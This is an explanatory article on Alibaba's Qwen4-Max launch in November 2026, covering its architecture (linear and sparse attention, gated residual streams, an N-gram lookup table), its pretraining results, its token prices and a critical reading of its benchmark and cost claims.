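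These terms applied only to interactive use, with a person working in a coding or agent tool. Alibaba forbids subscribers to call the models from automated scripts or build them into an application, and it can suspend those who do. The ban kept companies from building products on a model that would disappear after two weeks. It also hindered independent testing, because a benchmark is usually a script that sends a model hundreds or thousands of questions and marks the answers. Anyone who wanted to run one without breaking the terms needed Alibaba's permission or had to wait for pay-as-you-go access on 16 November.

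### What the first demonstrations can show

On 11 November, Alibaba claimed progress on a number of practical tasks but, 凤凰网 noted, did not name the tests, give scores or provide figures comparing the model with its predecessor. It also withheld the number of parameters, the training data and the pay-as-you-go price, and did not say whether it would release the weights. Without figures, people looked at the demonstrations.

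Most of these were 3D scenes and games that run in a web browser. 新智元 made two of its own. One was a dungeon game in which a cloaked explorer carries a torch past brick walls and treasure chests, with part of the nearest wall cut away so the player can see into the room. The other was a marble run with walnut supports and brass tracks, where a lift carries the marbles back to the top. A viewer can rotate the machine, stop the lift, or click a marble and follow it along the track.

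The article also collected examples from users who had tried Qwen4 before the public launch:

| Demonstration | Time or tokens | The user's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Castle with a dungeon, made in Qwen Code | 200,000 tokens | – |
| Early version of a game like *Minecraft* | 2 hours 53 minutes, at the "Max" reasoning setting | At times felt like using Claude Fable 5 |
| Model of the White House with 68 rooms to walk through | 2 hours | Very good if it came from a 27-billion-parameter model |

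A scene like the marble run takes a long program in which the shapes, lighting, movement and controls all have to work together, and one serious error can leave the screen blank. The model can evidently write a working program of some complexity. Two to three hours for one scene is slow, though, and the article describes speed as possibly the only drawback of one animation, which took 2 hours and 8 minutes.

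They are much weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds. People tend to post their best results, and viewers can't tell from a video how many attempts came before it, how detailed the instructions were or whether somebody fixed the code by hand. Viewers can also miss mistakes in a result that looks good. The real White House has 132 rooms, about twice as many as the model built, but few people would notice the difference in a short clip. 新智元 praised the marbles' sense of weight, but marbles can look convincing even when their motion is physically wrong.

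One user compared Qwen4 with Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen by asking both for an animation of a rocket taking off and landing. Qwen4's version had better detail and texture. However, this was a single prompt, and the Gemini model was from Google's faster "Flash" line, whereas Qwen4-Max is Alibaba's flagship. It is also unclear which Qwen4 model was used, as with the other demonstrations from before the launch.

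The demonstrations made little use of the million-token window. The instructions for a scene can fit in a paragraph, and even the castle's 200,000 tokens would fill only a fifth of the window. None of the examples required the model to work with a large body of existing material, which is the main reason to want such a long context.

Although 新智元's tone is close to that of an advertisement, it placed the preview below both Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model that became widely available on the same day. It also wondered whether the finished Qwen4 could keep revising a more complicated project, finding the faults and completing the functions one by one.

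## The architecture disclosed on 16 November 2026

Alibaba described the design of Qwen4-Max in its launch post on 16 November, but most of it had been public since 26 August, when the Qwen Team released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a much smaller model with downloadable weights. *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) covered the release that day as a first look at the next generation. 박정환 (2026) pointed out in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, an article on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, that the model's configuration file gives its type as "qwen4_exp", short for Qwen4 experimental. The early-November rumours of a Qwen4 with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, were probably about this model, since the size matches.

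The launch post has a diagram and a short description of each change. It contains no formulas and cites no earlier research, according to 박정환 (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*. The formulas are in the August paper on Flash-Next, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The settings given below, such as block size, come from that paper. Qwen4-Max has the same parts, but its settings may differ.

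| | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | 2.4 trillion parameters | 2.4 trillion parameters |
| Active for each token | 95 billion | 71 billion |
| Lookup table (N-gram embedding) | none | 328 billion parameters |
| Three layers in four | Gated DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet |
| Every fourth layer | ordinary attention | Qwen Sparse Attention |
| Path between layers | one stream | four gated branches |

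### Why a million tokens is expensive

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token passes through all of them as a vector (a list of numbers). Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. For each token, the layer calculates three shorter vectors: a query, which works like a search term; a key, like the label on a file; and a value, like the file's contents. The layer compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The better the match, the more of that earlier token's value goes into the output. A layer runs several of these searches, called "heads", in parallel.

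Ordinary attention compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so the first token requires one comparison and the millionth requires a million. For n tokens, the total is n(n + 1)/2, or about 500 billion comparisons for a million tokens, in each head of each layer. For 100,000 tokens, the total is about 5 billion, so making the text ten times longer requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

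Flash-Next, for example, has 48 layers, with 24 query heads in each attention layer, according to *GateSight* (2026), a study of how to reduce the memory such models need. If all 48 layers used ordinary attention, a million-token input would take 576 trillion comparisons before the model generated its first output token.

Memory is the other problem. The server keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it does not have to recalculate them for every new token. Flash-Next saves space by having its 24 query heads share two sets of keys and values. Assuming each key and each value has 256 numbers of two bytes, one token would take up about 2 kilobytes in one layer and 98 kilobytes in 48 layers. A single user's request of a million tokens would then take up 98 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100 chip.

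The server also has to read the cache again for every token it generates. With ordinary attention throughout, a 1,000-token answer to that request would require moving 98 terabytes of data. This is why a long context slows down generation as well as delaying the first token.

### Gated DeltaNet, a memory of fixed size

Three of every four layers in Qwen4-Max are Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layers, which do not use a cache. Instead, a GDN layer keeps one table of numbers per head, called the state, and updates it after each token. The state stays the same size however many tokens the model processes.

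At each position t, the layer calculates a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value vₜ, as in ordinary attention. It also calculates two gates, αₜ and βₜ, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The state S is a matrix with one row for each number in the key and one column for each number in the value. In the notation of Qiu and colleagues, slightly simplified, the update has four steps:

| Step | Formula | What happens |
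|---|---|---|
| Fade | S′ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ | Everything in the old state shrinks by the same factor |
| Compare | eₜ = vₜ − S′ᵀkₜ | The layer looks up what the state already holds for this key and works out the error eₜ |
| Write | Sₜ = S′ + βₜ kₜ eₜᵀ | It corrects the state by a share βₜ of the error |
| Read | yₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ | It looks up the query and outputs the answer yₜ |

The raised T means the rows and columns of the matrix or vector are swapped so that the multiplication works. Before the update, the layer scales every key and query to length 1.

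In a small example, each key has two numbers and each value has one, so the state is a pair of numbers. The text has given the price of apples as 10 and of pears as 30. The key for apples is (1, 0) and the key for pears is (0, 1), so the state is (10, 30). The text then gives a new price for apples, 20. For this update, α is 0.9 and, to keep the sums simple, β is 1.

The state fades to (9, 27). The lookup for apples returns 9, so the error is 20 − 9 = 11. Adding this to the first number gives (20, 27), so the layer has replaced the old price of apples with the new one. A simpler kind of linear attention, which only adds, would have stored 10 + 20 = 30. With β = 0.5, the layer would have corrected half the error and stored 14.5.

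The example also shows how such a memory loses information. The stored price of pears has dropped from 30 to 27, although nothing in the text changed it, because fading affects the whole state. The layer sets α separately for each token, so it can learn to fade very little, but even slight fading compounds over a million tokens. For 37 per cent of a stored number to survive that long, α has to average 0.999999.

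With two-number keys, the state can also hold only two entries without interference between them. If we add plums at a price of 50, with the key (0.6, 0.8) and no fading, the lookup first returns 33.6, so the error is 16.4 and the new state is about (29.8, 40.1). Plums now come back correctly as 50, but apples and pears come back incorrectly as 29.8 and 40.1.

Real states are much larger. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8-Max lists keys and values of 128 numbers, with 128 value heads in each layer. One head's state therefore has 16,384 numbers and can hold at most 128 entries without interference. All 69 GDN layers together hold about 145 million numbers, or 290 megabytes at two bytes each. That is far smaller than a KV cache of many gigabytes, but it cannot preserve every detail of 1,500 pages.

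Qiu and colleagues write that no finite memory exactly reproduces the direct retrieval of single tokens, which is why every fourth layer is an attention layer. For example, a GDN layer could fail to preserve an invoice number on page 40 exactly, but an attention layer can still retrieve it.

To test the mixture, the team trained three models, each with 25 billion parameters, on 480 billion tokens. One used ordinary attention in every layer. The other two used it in every fourth layer. In the remaining layers, one used GDN and the other used sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 128 tokens.

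| Layers | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention only | 49.87 |
| Sliding window, with every fourth layer ordinary | 51.15 |
| GDN, with every fourth layer ordinary | 53.81 |

The GDN mixture, which needs less compute than ordinary attention, beat it on eight of the nine benchmarks. The exception was EvalPlus, a set of short programming tasks. The experiment is good evidence that GDN does not harm general ability. It provides little evidence about performance at the far end of a million-token window, because the benchmarks are mostly short questions and the models had trained on texts of at most 32,000 tokens.

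### Qwen Sparse Attention, a search before the search

Qwen3.8-Max already had the three-to-one pattern. What Qwen4-Max changes is the fourth layer, where Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA) takes the place of ordinary attention. Instead of comparing the current token with everything before it, the layer first runs a cheap search to find the passages that are likely to matter. A small component, the indexer, does this with short queries and keys of its own. In Flash-Next it works like this:

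1. The indexer divides the earlier text into blocks of four tokens and averages the four keys in each block into one.
2. It compares the current token's query with every block's key in four small heads, counts negative matches as zero, and adds up the four results. As a formula, the score of block b is the sum over the heads h of max(0, qₕ · k_b).
3. It picks the 512 blocks with the highest scores, which contain 2,048 tokens.
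4. The layer's 24 main heads run ordinary attention over those 2,048 tokens, plus up to three tokens at the end that do not yet fill a block.

If Qwen4-Max uses the same numbers, 24 heads of ordinary attention would need 24 million comparisons for the millionth token. With QSA, the indexer would compare 250,000 blocks in each of four heads, which makes a million comparisons, and the main heads would need another 49,000. The total would be about 23 times smaller, and the indexer would account for nearly all of it, so the size of the blocks matters. DeepSeek's earlier sparse attention, on which QSA builds, scores every token separately and would need four times as many comparisons in an indexer with the same number of heads.

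The effect on a whole million-token input, again with Flash-Next's layers and the assumed 256 numbers per key, is as follows:

| Design | Comparisons | KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| 48 layers of ordinary attention | 576 trillion | 98 GB |
| 36 GDN layers, 12 of ordinary attention | 144 trillion | 25 GB |
| 36 GDN layers, 12 of QSA | 6.6 trillion | 25 GB |

GDN accounts for the whole memory saving. QSA reads only a small part of the cache at a time, but the server still has to store every block because any of them might be relevant to a later token.

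The measured gain is smaller than these counts suggest. At a million tokens, Qiu and colleagues found that QSA ran 7.6 times as fast as ordinary attention when reading the input and 4.9 times as fast when generating text. Sorting the scores and fetching scattered blocks from memory presumably account for some of the difference. These figures cover only the attention calculation. The rest of the network takes as long as before, so a user would see a smaller speedup. The paper reports no gain below about 64,000 tokens.

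Qwen4-Max also has a multi-token prediction module, which drafts several tokens at once so that the main network can check them together. In Flash-Next, the module reuses the indexer's choice of blocks from one drafted token to the next. This did not reduce the number of tokens each check yielded, which averaged 4.07, compared with 4.06 with ordinary attention.

The indexer may miss a block that matters, and averaging makes this more likely. Suppose one token in a block matches the query with a strength of 8 and the other three do not match at all. The block's average is 2, so it ranks below a block of four tokens that each match with a strength of 3. (The real calculation also rescales the averages.) The team tried to counter this by training the indexer to predict the strongest attention within each block rather than the average.

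That training had two stages. First, the indexer trained on about 2 billion tokens, learning which blocks the model concentrated on when it used ordinary attention. Then the whole model trained with sparse attention for another 200 billion tokens. The second stage was necessary because switching on the indexer without it clearly reduced accuracy in smaller test models.

On eight general benchmarks, Flash-Next averaged 76.8 with QSA and 75.9 with ordinary attention. The long-text tests included RULER, which hides facts in filler text, and a version of MRCR with eight similar passages.

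| Test and length in tokens | Ordinary attention | QSA |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, up to 128,000 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| RULER, 512,000 to 1 million | 90.1 | 93.0 |
| MRCR, 128,000 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| MRCR, 256,000 | 94.2 | 93.0 |
| MRCR, 512,000 | 30.7 | 40.5 |
| MRCR, 1 million | 20.7 | 26.4 |

Up to 256,000 tokens, QSA scores about a point lower than ordinary attention on MRCR. Beyond that it scores higher, but both do poorly. The model finds the right passage 93 per cent of the time in a quarter of its window but 26 per cent of the time in the full window, so it does not have a useful million-token memory, at least for this task. RULER shows little of this decline, with a score of 93 even at the longest lengths.

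Performance drops sharply just past 256,000 tokens, the length of the training texts. Qwen4-Max may well do better, because Alibaba seems to have trained the Qwen4 generation on longer texts. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to running a small open model from the same family, describes that model's million-token window as native, whereas Flash-Next's native window is 262,144 tokens.

*LOCKS* (2026), a paper on a rival selection method, tested Flash-Next with its indexer limited to between 64 and 512 tokens, instead of the usual 2,048, while the model was generating its answers. On AIME26, a competition with 30 hard mathematics problems, accuracy was 86.7 per cent with 512 tokens, 80.0 with 256 and 66.7 with 64. On 50 easier problems from MATH-500, the 64-token limit did not reduce accuracy. With one attempt per AIME26 problem, the two-problem gap between 512 and 256 tokens could be luck,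 but the drop from 26 correct answers to 20 with 64 tokens probably isn't. Long chains of reasoning evidently depend on many earlier tokens at once.

This suggests that long-context jobs are risky when the evidence is spread throughout the text, as in counting every contract that lacks a clause. At a million tokens, a budget of 2,048 tokens is 0.2 per cent of the text, or about three pages out of 1,500, which is plenty for finding one clause in a contract. The model selects new blocks for every token it generates, and each QSA layer makes its own selection, so it can use more of the text over a long answer. Neither RULER nor MRCR thoroughly tests jobs with such widely spread evidence.

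### The gated residual

In a standard model, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives and passes the sum to the next layer. This running sum, called the residual stream, gives information a direct route forward through the network and, during training, gives corrections a direct route back. Both uses matter, though Deutscher describes only the second. Because a single stream combines all the layers' outputs in one sum, what later layers add can obscure the output of an early layer.

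Qwen4-Max has four parallel streams, or branches. Each layer has a read gate, which decides how much to take from each branch, and a write gate, which decides how much of its output to add to each. With R₁ to R₄ for the branches, x for what the layer reads and y for its output, Flash-Next's version is:

x = ¼ (G₁ ⊙ R₁ + G₂ ⊙ R₂ + G₃ ⊙ R₃ + G₄ ⊙ R₄)

new Rᵢ = Rᵢ + sᵢ y

The read gate Gᵢ has a separate value between 0 and 1 for every number in the branch, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The write gate sᵢ is a single value between 0 and 2 for the whole branch. The network calculates both from the current contents of all four branches, so they change from token to token. (Before reading, the layer also rescales each branch to a standard size, which the formula leaves out.)

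For example, if four branches hold the single numbers 8, 4, 2 and 2, and their read gates are 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, the layer reads (7.2 + 0.4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.4. If the layer's output is 3 and its write gates are 0, 1, 1.5 and 0.5, the branches then hold 8, 7, 6.5 and 3.5. The 8 is unchanged, so a much later layer can still read it.

Trained models seem to use the branches in this way. In each of five models that Qiu and colleagues examined, one branch carried information over long distances, typically about 11 layers, and the other three carried it between nearby layers. In one 20-layer model, the output of the first GDN layer supplied 13.8 per cent of the input to the attention layer at position 15, compared with 2 per cent in a matching single-stream model. The long-range connections mostly ended in attention layers.

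The idea of widening the residual stream came from outside Alibaba. 박정환 noticed the likeness to hyper-connections, a 2024 design, and to mHC, a more stable variant from DeepSeek, but could not tell from the launch post whether Qwen4-Max uses the same method. The August paper cites both designs and explains how Flash-Next differs from them. Hyper-connections include a step that mixes the branches with one another. The Qwen Team removed this step because it added little and required reading all four branches an extra time, and made the read gate finer instead.

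| Residual design (25-billion-parameter models) | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Single stream | 50.91 |
| mHC with fixed gates | 52.49 |
| mHC with gates that depend on the text | 54.47 |
| Gated residual | 54.66 |

Nearly all the gain over a single stream comes from what the gated residual and mHC have in common. The gated residual's advantage over mHC is a negligible 0.19 points, so the reasons to prefer it are that it uses fewer resources and trains more smoothly.

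Four branches still require moving more data than one. The team tried letting each layer read only its two strongest branches. Pretraining results hardly changed, but the model was clearly worse after the later stages of training, so the team dropped the idea. Storing each number in the branches in one byte instead of two worked with almost no loss.

### The N-gram embedding

A language model first uses a table, called an embedding, to turn each token into a vector. "York" gets the same vector whether the text is about Yorkshire or New York, so later layers have to distinguish the two. An N-gram is a run of N tokens. An N-gram embedding adds a second, much larger table with entries for runs such as "New York", so the model can look up common combinations instead of assembling them from their parts.

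Qwen4-Max looks up vectors in a table at its second layer. In Flash-Next, the software puts the two or three tokens ending at the current position through a hash function, which turns them into a row number. It fetches the vector in that row, and a gate adjusts how much of it to add to the residual stream, depending on the context. Because the row number depends only on the tokens, the server can compute in advance which rows it will need. It can therefore keep the table in ordinary, cheaper memory and fetch the rows while the AI chips are still working on the first layer.

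Deutscher compares the table to a cache of frequent calculations. This reasonably describes its purpose, but the entries are parameters learned in training, not saved results.

Qwen4-Max's table has 328 billion parameters, and the number of entries can be estimated from Flash-Next. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists 20 million entries for Flash-Next's 51-billion-parameter table, or about 2,560 parameters per entry. This appears to match the length of Flash-Next's internal vectors, as estimated from its other settings. If Qwen4-Max's entries also match its vectors, and those vectors have 8,192 numbers as in Qwen3.8-Max, its table has almost exactly 40 million entries.

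A vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens allows some 62 billion possible pairs, before counting triples, so even 40 million rows are far too few to give every combination its own. Most combinations never occur, but unrelated ones will sometimes share a row, giving the model a vector that is partly about something else. Using several hash functions reduces this problem because two combinations rarely collide in all of them. The context gate can also reduce the weight of an entry that doesn't fit.

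The experiments in Qiu and colleagues support adding such a table, within limits. A table with 12.5 million entries raised a small model's average from 45.4 to 47.9. Larger tables kept reducing the prediction error, but most scores stopped improving:

| Entries in the table | Prediction error (loss) | MATH | MMLU-Pro | C-Eval (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.585 | 32.5 | 33.4 | 66.9 |
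| 5 million | 1.553 | 37.4 | 34.5 | 71.8 |
| 12.5 million | 1.541 | 37.3 | 35.8 | 72.1 |
| 25 million | 1.534 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 73.8 |
| 50 million | 1.526 | 35.3 | 35.2 | 74.9 |

Only Chinese kept improving. In a separate experiment, the team removed experts to make room for the table while keeping the total number of parameters the same, and scores did not clearly improve. The table is therefore useful as a low-overhead addition, but it is a poor substitute for the rest of the network.

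DeepSeek published a similar design, Engram, earlier in 2026. The launch post does not mention Engram, but the August paper credits it for the context gate. Unsloth also uses that name for the table in the small Qwen4 model. The model's own name, Qwen4-35B-A3B, indicates 35 billion parameters, but Qwen's download page lists 57 billion, and the table accounts for the difference. Unsloth puts the table in a separate file that can stay on an ordinary solid-state drive, and the program reads only the rows it needs. At one byte per parameter, the full download is 62.3 gigabytes, but only 40.5 have to fit in memory.

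### How much of the model runs for each token

Qwen4-Max uses 3.0 per cent of its main network for each token, down from 4.0 per cent in Qwen3.8-Max. Active parameters fell by a quarter, from 95 billion to 71 billion, while the main network's total size stayed the same. Including the lookup table, Qwen4-Max is the larger model, at about 2.73 trillion parameters.

Each active parameter requires roughly two arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. That makes 142 billion operations per token, down from 190 billion, excluding attention's comparisons. The drop in active parameters is one reason Alibaba could lower its prices. It reduces computation for every request, whereas QSA helps only with long ones.

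Memory requirements have not fallen. A server still needs access to all 2.4 trillion parameters, plus at least 328 gigabytes of ordinary memory for the table. Using a quarter less computation per token could in principle make answers worse, unless the other changes make up for it.

### The evidence from pretraining

Alibaba's main evidence for this comes from pretraining. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Sometimes the loss suddenly jumps in the middle of a run, and engineers may have to go back to an earlier saved copy and lose days of work. Alibaba reports that Qwen4-Max had no such jumps during pretraining, and mainly credits the architecture and improvements in the training method.

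The August paper makes this believable. The team deliberately destabilised small models by making the training steps too large. At four times the best step size, the old design had 183 spikes per 10,000 steps and the new one had none. Some of the improvement came from the new recipe's different optimizer, the rule for turning errors into adjustments. At twice the best step size, changing the optimizer alone cut the spikes from 4.3 to 0.2 per 10,000 steps. To isolate the effect of gating, the team added a similar gate to a model with the old optimizer. At three times the best step size, the gate cut the spikes from 32 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps.

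박정환 reports that the published loss curve falls from about 1.8 to about 1.04. If Alibaba uses natural logarithms, as is customary, the model's typical probability for the correct next token rose from 17 per cent to 35 per cent. An untrained model with a vocabulary of this size would start at about 12.4, so the steep fall at the beginning is missing from the graph or too narrow to see. The horizontal axis shows the percentage of training completed instead of the number of tokens. Without the token count, nobody outside Alibaba can tell how much the training cost or whether Qwen4-Max was just trained on more text than its predecessor.

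Alibaba also compared the base model (the model straight after pretraining) with four others on in-house collections of text about knowledge, code, question answering and science. It measured how well each model predicted the text in bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text, divided by the text's length in bytes. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens makes the scores easier to compare, because models split the same text into different tokens.

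Qwen4-Max had the lowest bits per byte in all four areas, ahead of Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro. Its figures were 5 to 13 per cent below those of Qwen3.8-Max. The largest improvement was in knowledge, from 0.560 to 0.486 bits per byte (the chart shows these values multiplied by ten). For a four-byte token, this raises the typical probability given to the right token from 21 to 26 per cent. This is a substantial gain for a model that uses a quarter less computation per token.

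It is unclear how much of Qwen4-Max's test performance comes from its architecture, because Alibaba changed the training method at the same time and may have changed the data. The test texts are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether some of them were in Qwen's training data, or whether they resemble that data more closely than they resemble its rivals'. The small experiments in the August paper are better evidence of the architecture's effect because each changed only one or two things.

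Those experiments also give a reason not to read too much into bits per byte, which measures the same thing as loss. A bigger lookup table steadily lowered the loss, but most test scores did not change. Qwen4-Max has a very big lookup table, so some of the 13 per cent improvement in knowledge could come from better recall of common phrases, with no matching gain on harder tasks.

Some faults also do not show up in pretraining figures. When the team removed the position information from the type of attention layer that Flash-Next uses, pretraining looked almost the same, but the finished model was much more likely to generate text without ever stopping.

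## Alibaba's own results: prices, benchmarks and long tasks

Alibaba put Qwen4-Max on general sale through QwenCloud on Monday 16 November, TechNode reports. Developers could pay by the token and build the model into their own products. Alibaba also published most of what it had held back five days earlier, including a price list, 16 benchmark results and a set of long tasks the model had worked through.

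### Prices

Input and output tokens cost 25 per cent less on Qwen4-Max than on Qwen3.8-Max, and cached input tokens cost 70 per cent less, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*. The old cached price in the table is calculated from that 70 per cent cut.

| Price per million tokens | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Output | $6.00 | $4.50 |
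| Reading cached input | $0.25 | $0.075 |
| Storing text in the cache for five minutes | – | $1.875 |
| Storing text in the cache for an hour | – | $3.00 |

These are the international prices. WATTBA's *Alibaba lanceert Qwen4-Max* (2026) reports the 25 per cent cut for Singapore. TrustList lists slightly lower rates for Beijing, of $1.413 for input and $4.24 for output.

Caching text for five minutes costs a quarter more than ordinary input, so it saves money the first time a developer sends the same text again. Caching it for an hour costs twice as much as ordinary input and saves money from the second repeat. If a lawyer asks ten questions about 600,000 tokens of contracts within an hour, the input costs $9.00 without a cache. With the one-hour cache, it costs $1.80 for the first question and 4.5 cents for each of the other nine, or about $2.20 in all.

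Alibaba charges the same rate for inputs of any length up to a million tokens, TrustList found, while some providers charge more per token for long prompts. A million tokens of input cost $1.50, and the longest possible reply, 393,216 tokens, costs $1.77. A reply that long probably leaves room for only 606,784 tokens of input, and a request of that size would cost $2.68, compared with $3.57 on Qwen3.8-Max.

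TrustList compares the output price with Google's $7.50 for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Such comparisons are only a rough guide to the cost of a job because models use different numbers of tokens, as the rise in cost per task from Qwen3.7-Max to Qwen3.8-Max showed.

### First on four benchmarks out of sixteen

Qwen4-Max came first on four of the 16 benchmarks, by 박정환's count. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the other twelve between them.

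Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon lead none of the benchmarks. Both rank well above Qwen4-Max in outside tests, so Alibaba most likely did not include them, perhaps only because they were just days old when it published its results. Qwen4-Max's four first places are therefore against a slightly weaker set of models than customers could choose from on 16 November.

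Two of the 16 tests are of particular interest because they both measure programming and point in opposite directions. Stan takes these scores from FourWeekMBA, a business site that read them off Alibaba's charts:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen4-Max | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 75.7 | 74.2 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 48.5 | 59.6 | 67.2 |

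Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.6 on the same version of DeepSWE in August, when GPT-5.6 Sol led Alibaba's table with 73.0. If the test conditions have stayed the same, Qwen4-Max has improved on its predecessor by 19 points in three and a half months and passed GPT-5.6 Sol's August score.

Qwen4-Max's 1.5-point lead over Opus 5.5 could be due entirely to the choice of harness if Alibaba again reported the better score from two harnesses, as it did in August. GPT-6 Astra was also in the comparison, so beating Opus 5.5 does not necessarily mean Qwen4-Max came first.

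On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Qwen4-Max is 11 points behind Opus 5.5 and nearly 19 behind Kimi K3.1. Differences in harness might explain part of these gaps, but probably not all of them. Qwen3.8-Max's August score can't be used as a baseline because it comes from an older version of the test.

### The claim about coding

News coverage presented the coding results in a much simpler form. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max "scored near the top of coding benchmarks" and outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. India's Deccan Chronicle printed the story under a subheading that wrongly credits both the claim and the model to Anthropic.

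This is wrong as a statement about coding in general, because Alibaba's own charts show Kimi K3.1 far ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Bloomberg names the Pro version and FourWeekMBA does not, but it would be odd for a Pro version to score 19 points lower than the plain one.

The claim could still be true of particular tests, such as Code Arena's web development leaderboard. *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* (一水, 2026) reports that Qwen4-Max is directly ahead of Fable 5.1 there. Voters judge how a page looks and behaves, which is only part of software engineering. Fable 5.1 was also no longer Anthropic's best model, since Fable 5.2 had come out the week before.

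Alibaba's "near the top" claim is fair for DeepSWE but hard to defend for Terminal-Bench 4.0. Stan similarly compares the two scores with the claim and calls the picture mixed.

### Work360

Most of the launch figures on efficiency come from Work360, a benchmark that Alibaba built to imitate professional work. 杨 reports that it divides that work into 26 fields, 182 subfields and 721 specialities. Qwen4-Max scored 52.69, and Qwen3.8-Max scored 47.74.

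凤凰网 describes this gain of just under five points as an improvement of more than 10 per cent, which is correct relative to the old score. If Work360 had one pass-or-fail task for each speciality, chance would typically move a score by nearly two points, so a gain of five would probably be real. With several tasks per speciality, the evidence would be stronger.

Neither 杨 nor 凤凰网 explains how Alibaba marks the tasks, so it is less clear what a score of 52.69 means in practice. The model might complete about half of the tasks and fail the rest, or it might typically get about half the marks on each one. An employer would care a lot about the difference, because a model that reliably finishes half of all jobs can save work, but one that leaves every job half done may add to it.

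Alibaba also designed and ran Work360, and trained the model being tested. Its recent training relies heavily on simulated workplaces, and the more closely these resemble the tasks in Work360, the less the score indicates how well the model handles unfamiliar work. Such overlap would not require cheating, since a company naturally uses the same idea of professional work to train its models and to test them.

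杨 and 凤凰网 compare the Work360 score only with Qwen3.8-Max's. That comparison can show that Alibaba's model has improved, but not whether a law firm or a factory should choose it over another company's model.

### Fewer tokens for the same work

Qwen4-Max used about 24 per cent fewer tokens than its predecessor on Work360 at Xhigh reasoning effort, and 35 per cent fewer at High. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it used about 48 per cent fewer at Xhigh and 49 per cent fewer at High.

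A model can use fewer tokens because it gives up early, so a drop in tokens is not always an improvement. Qwen4-Max scored below 50 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. 杨 writes that the comparison holds at equal performance, which would rule out giving up early, but does not explain how Alibaba matched the performance of two models with different scores. The most useful figure would be the number of tokens the model used on each task it completed.

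This worry is smaller on Work360, because the score rose while token use fell. The saving in tokens is also separate from the new architecture's reduction in computation per token. Whether the model takes 50,000 tokens or 30,000 to finish a spreadsheet depends mainly on how it has learned to work.

### Where the 62 per cent comes from

The average cost of a Work360 task fell from $4.43 to $1.67, a drop of 62 per cent. Both the number of tokens and the price per token changed, and the reported figures are enough to roughly separate their effects.

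The new cost is 37.7 per cent of the old one. At High, a task used 65 per cent as many tokens as before. Dividing 0.377 by 0.65 gives 0.58, so lower prices must have brought the bill down to 58 per cent of what the same tokens would have cost in August. Alibaba's coverage in the press does not tie the $1.67 to a level of reasoning effort, so the table has both:

| Effect on a $4.43 task | If measured at High | If measured at Xhigh |
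|---|---|---|
| Fewer tokens at the old prices | $2.88 (−35%) | $3.37 (−24%) |
| Old token count at the new prices | $2.57 (−42%) | $2.20 (−50%) |
| Both together | $1.67 (−62%) | $1.67 (−62%) |

Either way, the price cut lowered costs more than the token savings did. Only the token savings come from the model itself, since Alibaba could have cut its prices without releasing anything and can raise them again.

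A price effect of 42 or 50 per cent looks too large at first, since input and output became only 25 per cent cheaper. The rest comes from cached input. For the combined effect to reach 42 per cent, cached input must have made up about 38 per cent of the old bill, and for 50 per cent it must have made up about 56 per cent. (This ignores the charge for storing text and assumes that every kind of token fell by the same proportion.)

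At August's prices, that is $1.67 to $2.50 of cached input per task, or roughly 7 to 10 million tokens. An agent would use that many by rereading a 100,000-token history 70 to 100 times, which is plausible for a long office task.

The 62 per cent saving therefore applies to agents that take many steps and keep sending the same text. Other customers will save less. Suppose a customer sends 600,000 tokens of documents once and asks for a summary, and Qwen3.8-Max would have generated 10,000 tokens, including its reasoning. That request would have cost $1.26. Even if Qwen4-Max generates 35 per cent fewer tokens, the same request costs about 93 cents. The customer saves 26 per cent, nearly all of it from the lower input price.

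### Why the fall is smaller in yuan

杨 reports that the cost of the same average task in China fell 58 per cent, from 26.58 yuan to 11.16 yuan. The model did the same work in both cases, so the four-point difference must come from the price lists.

Alibaba's price lists treat a dollar as 6 yuan instead of using the market rate. Qwen3.8-Max cost 12 yuan per million input tokens and 36 yuan per million output tokens, according to 钛媒体's *千问迎战Kimi、DeepSeek，阿里的胜算在哪？*. Abroad, the same tokens cost $2 and $6. Dividing 26.58 by 4.43 also gives exactly 6.

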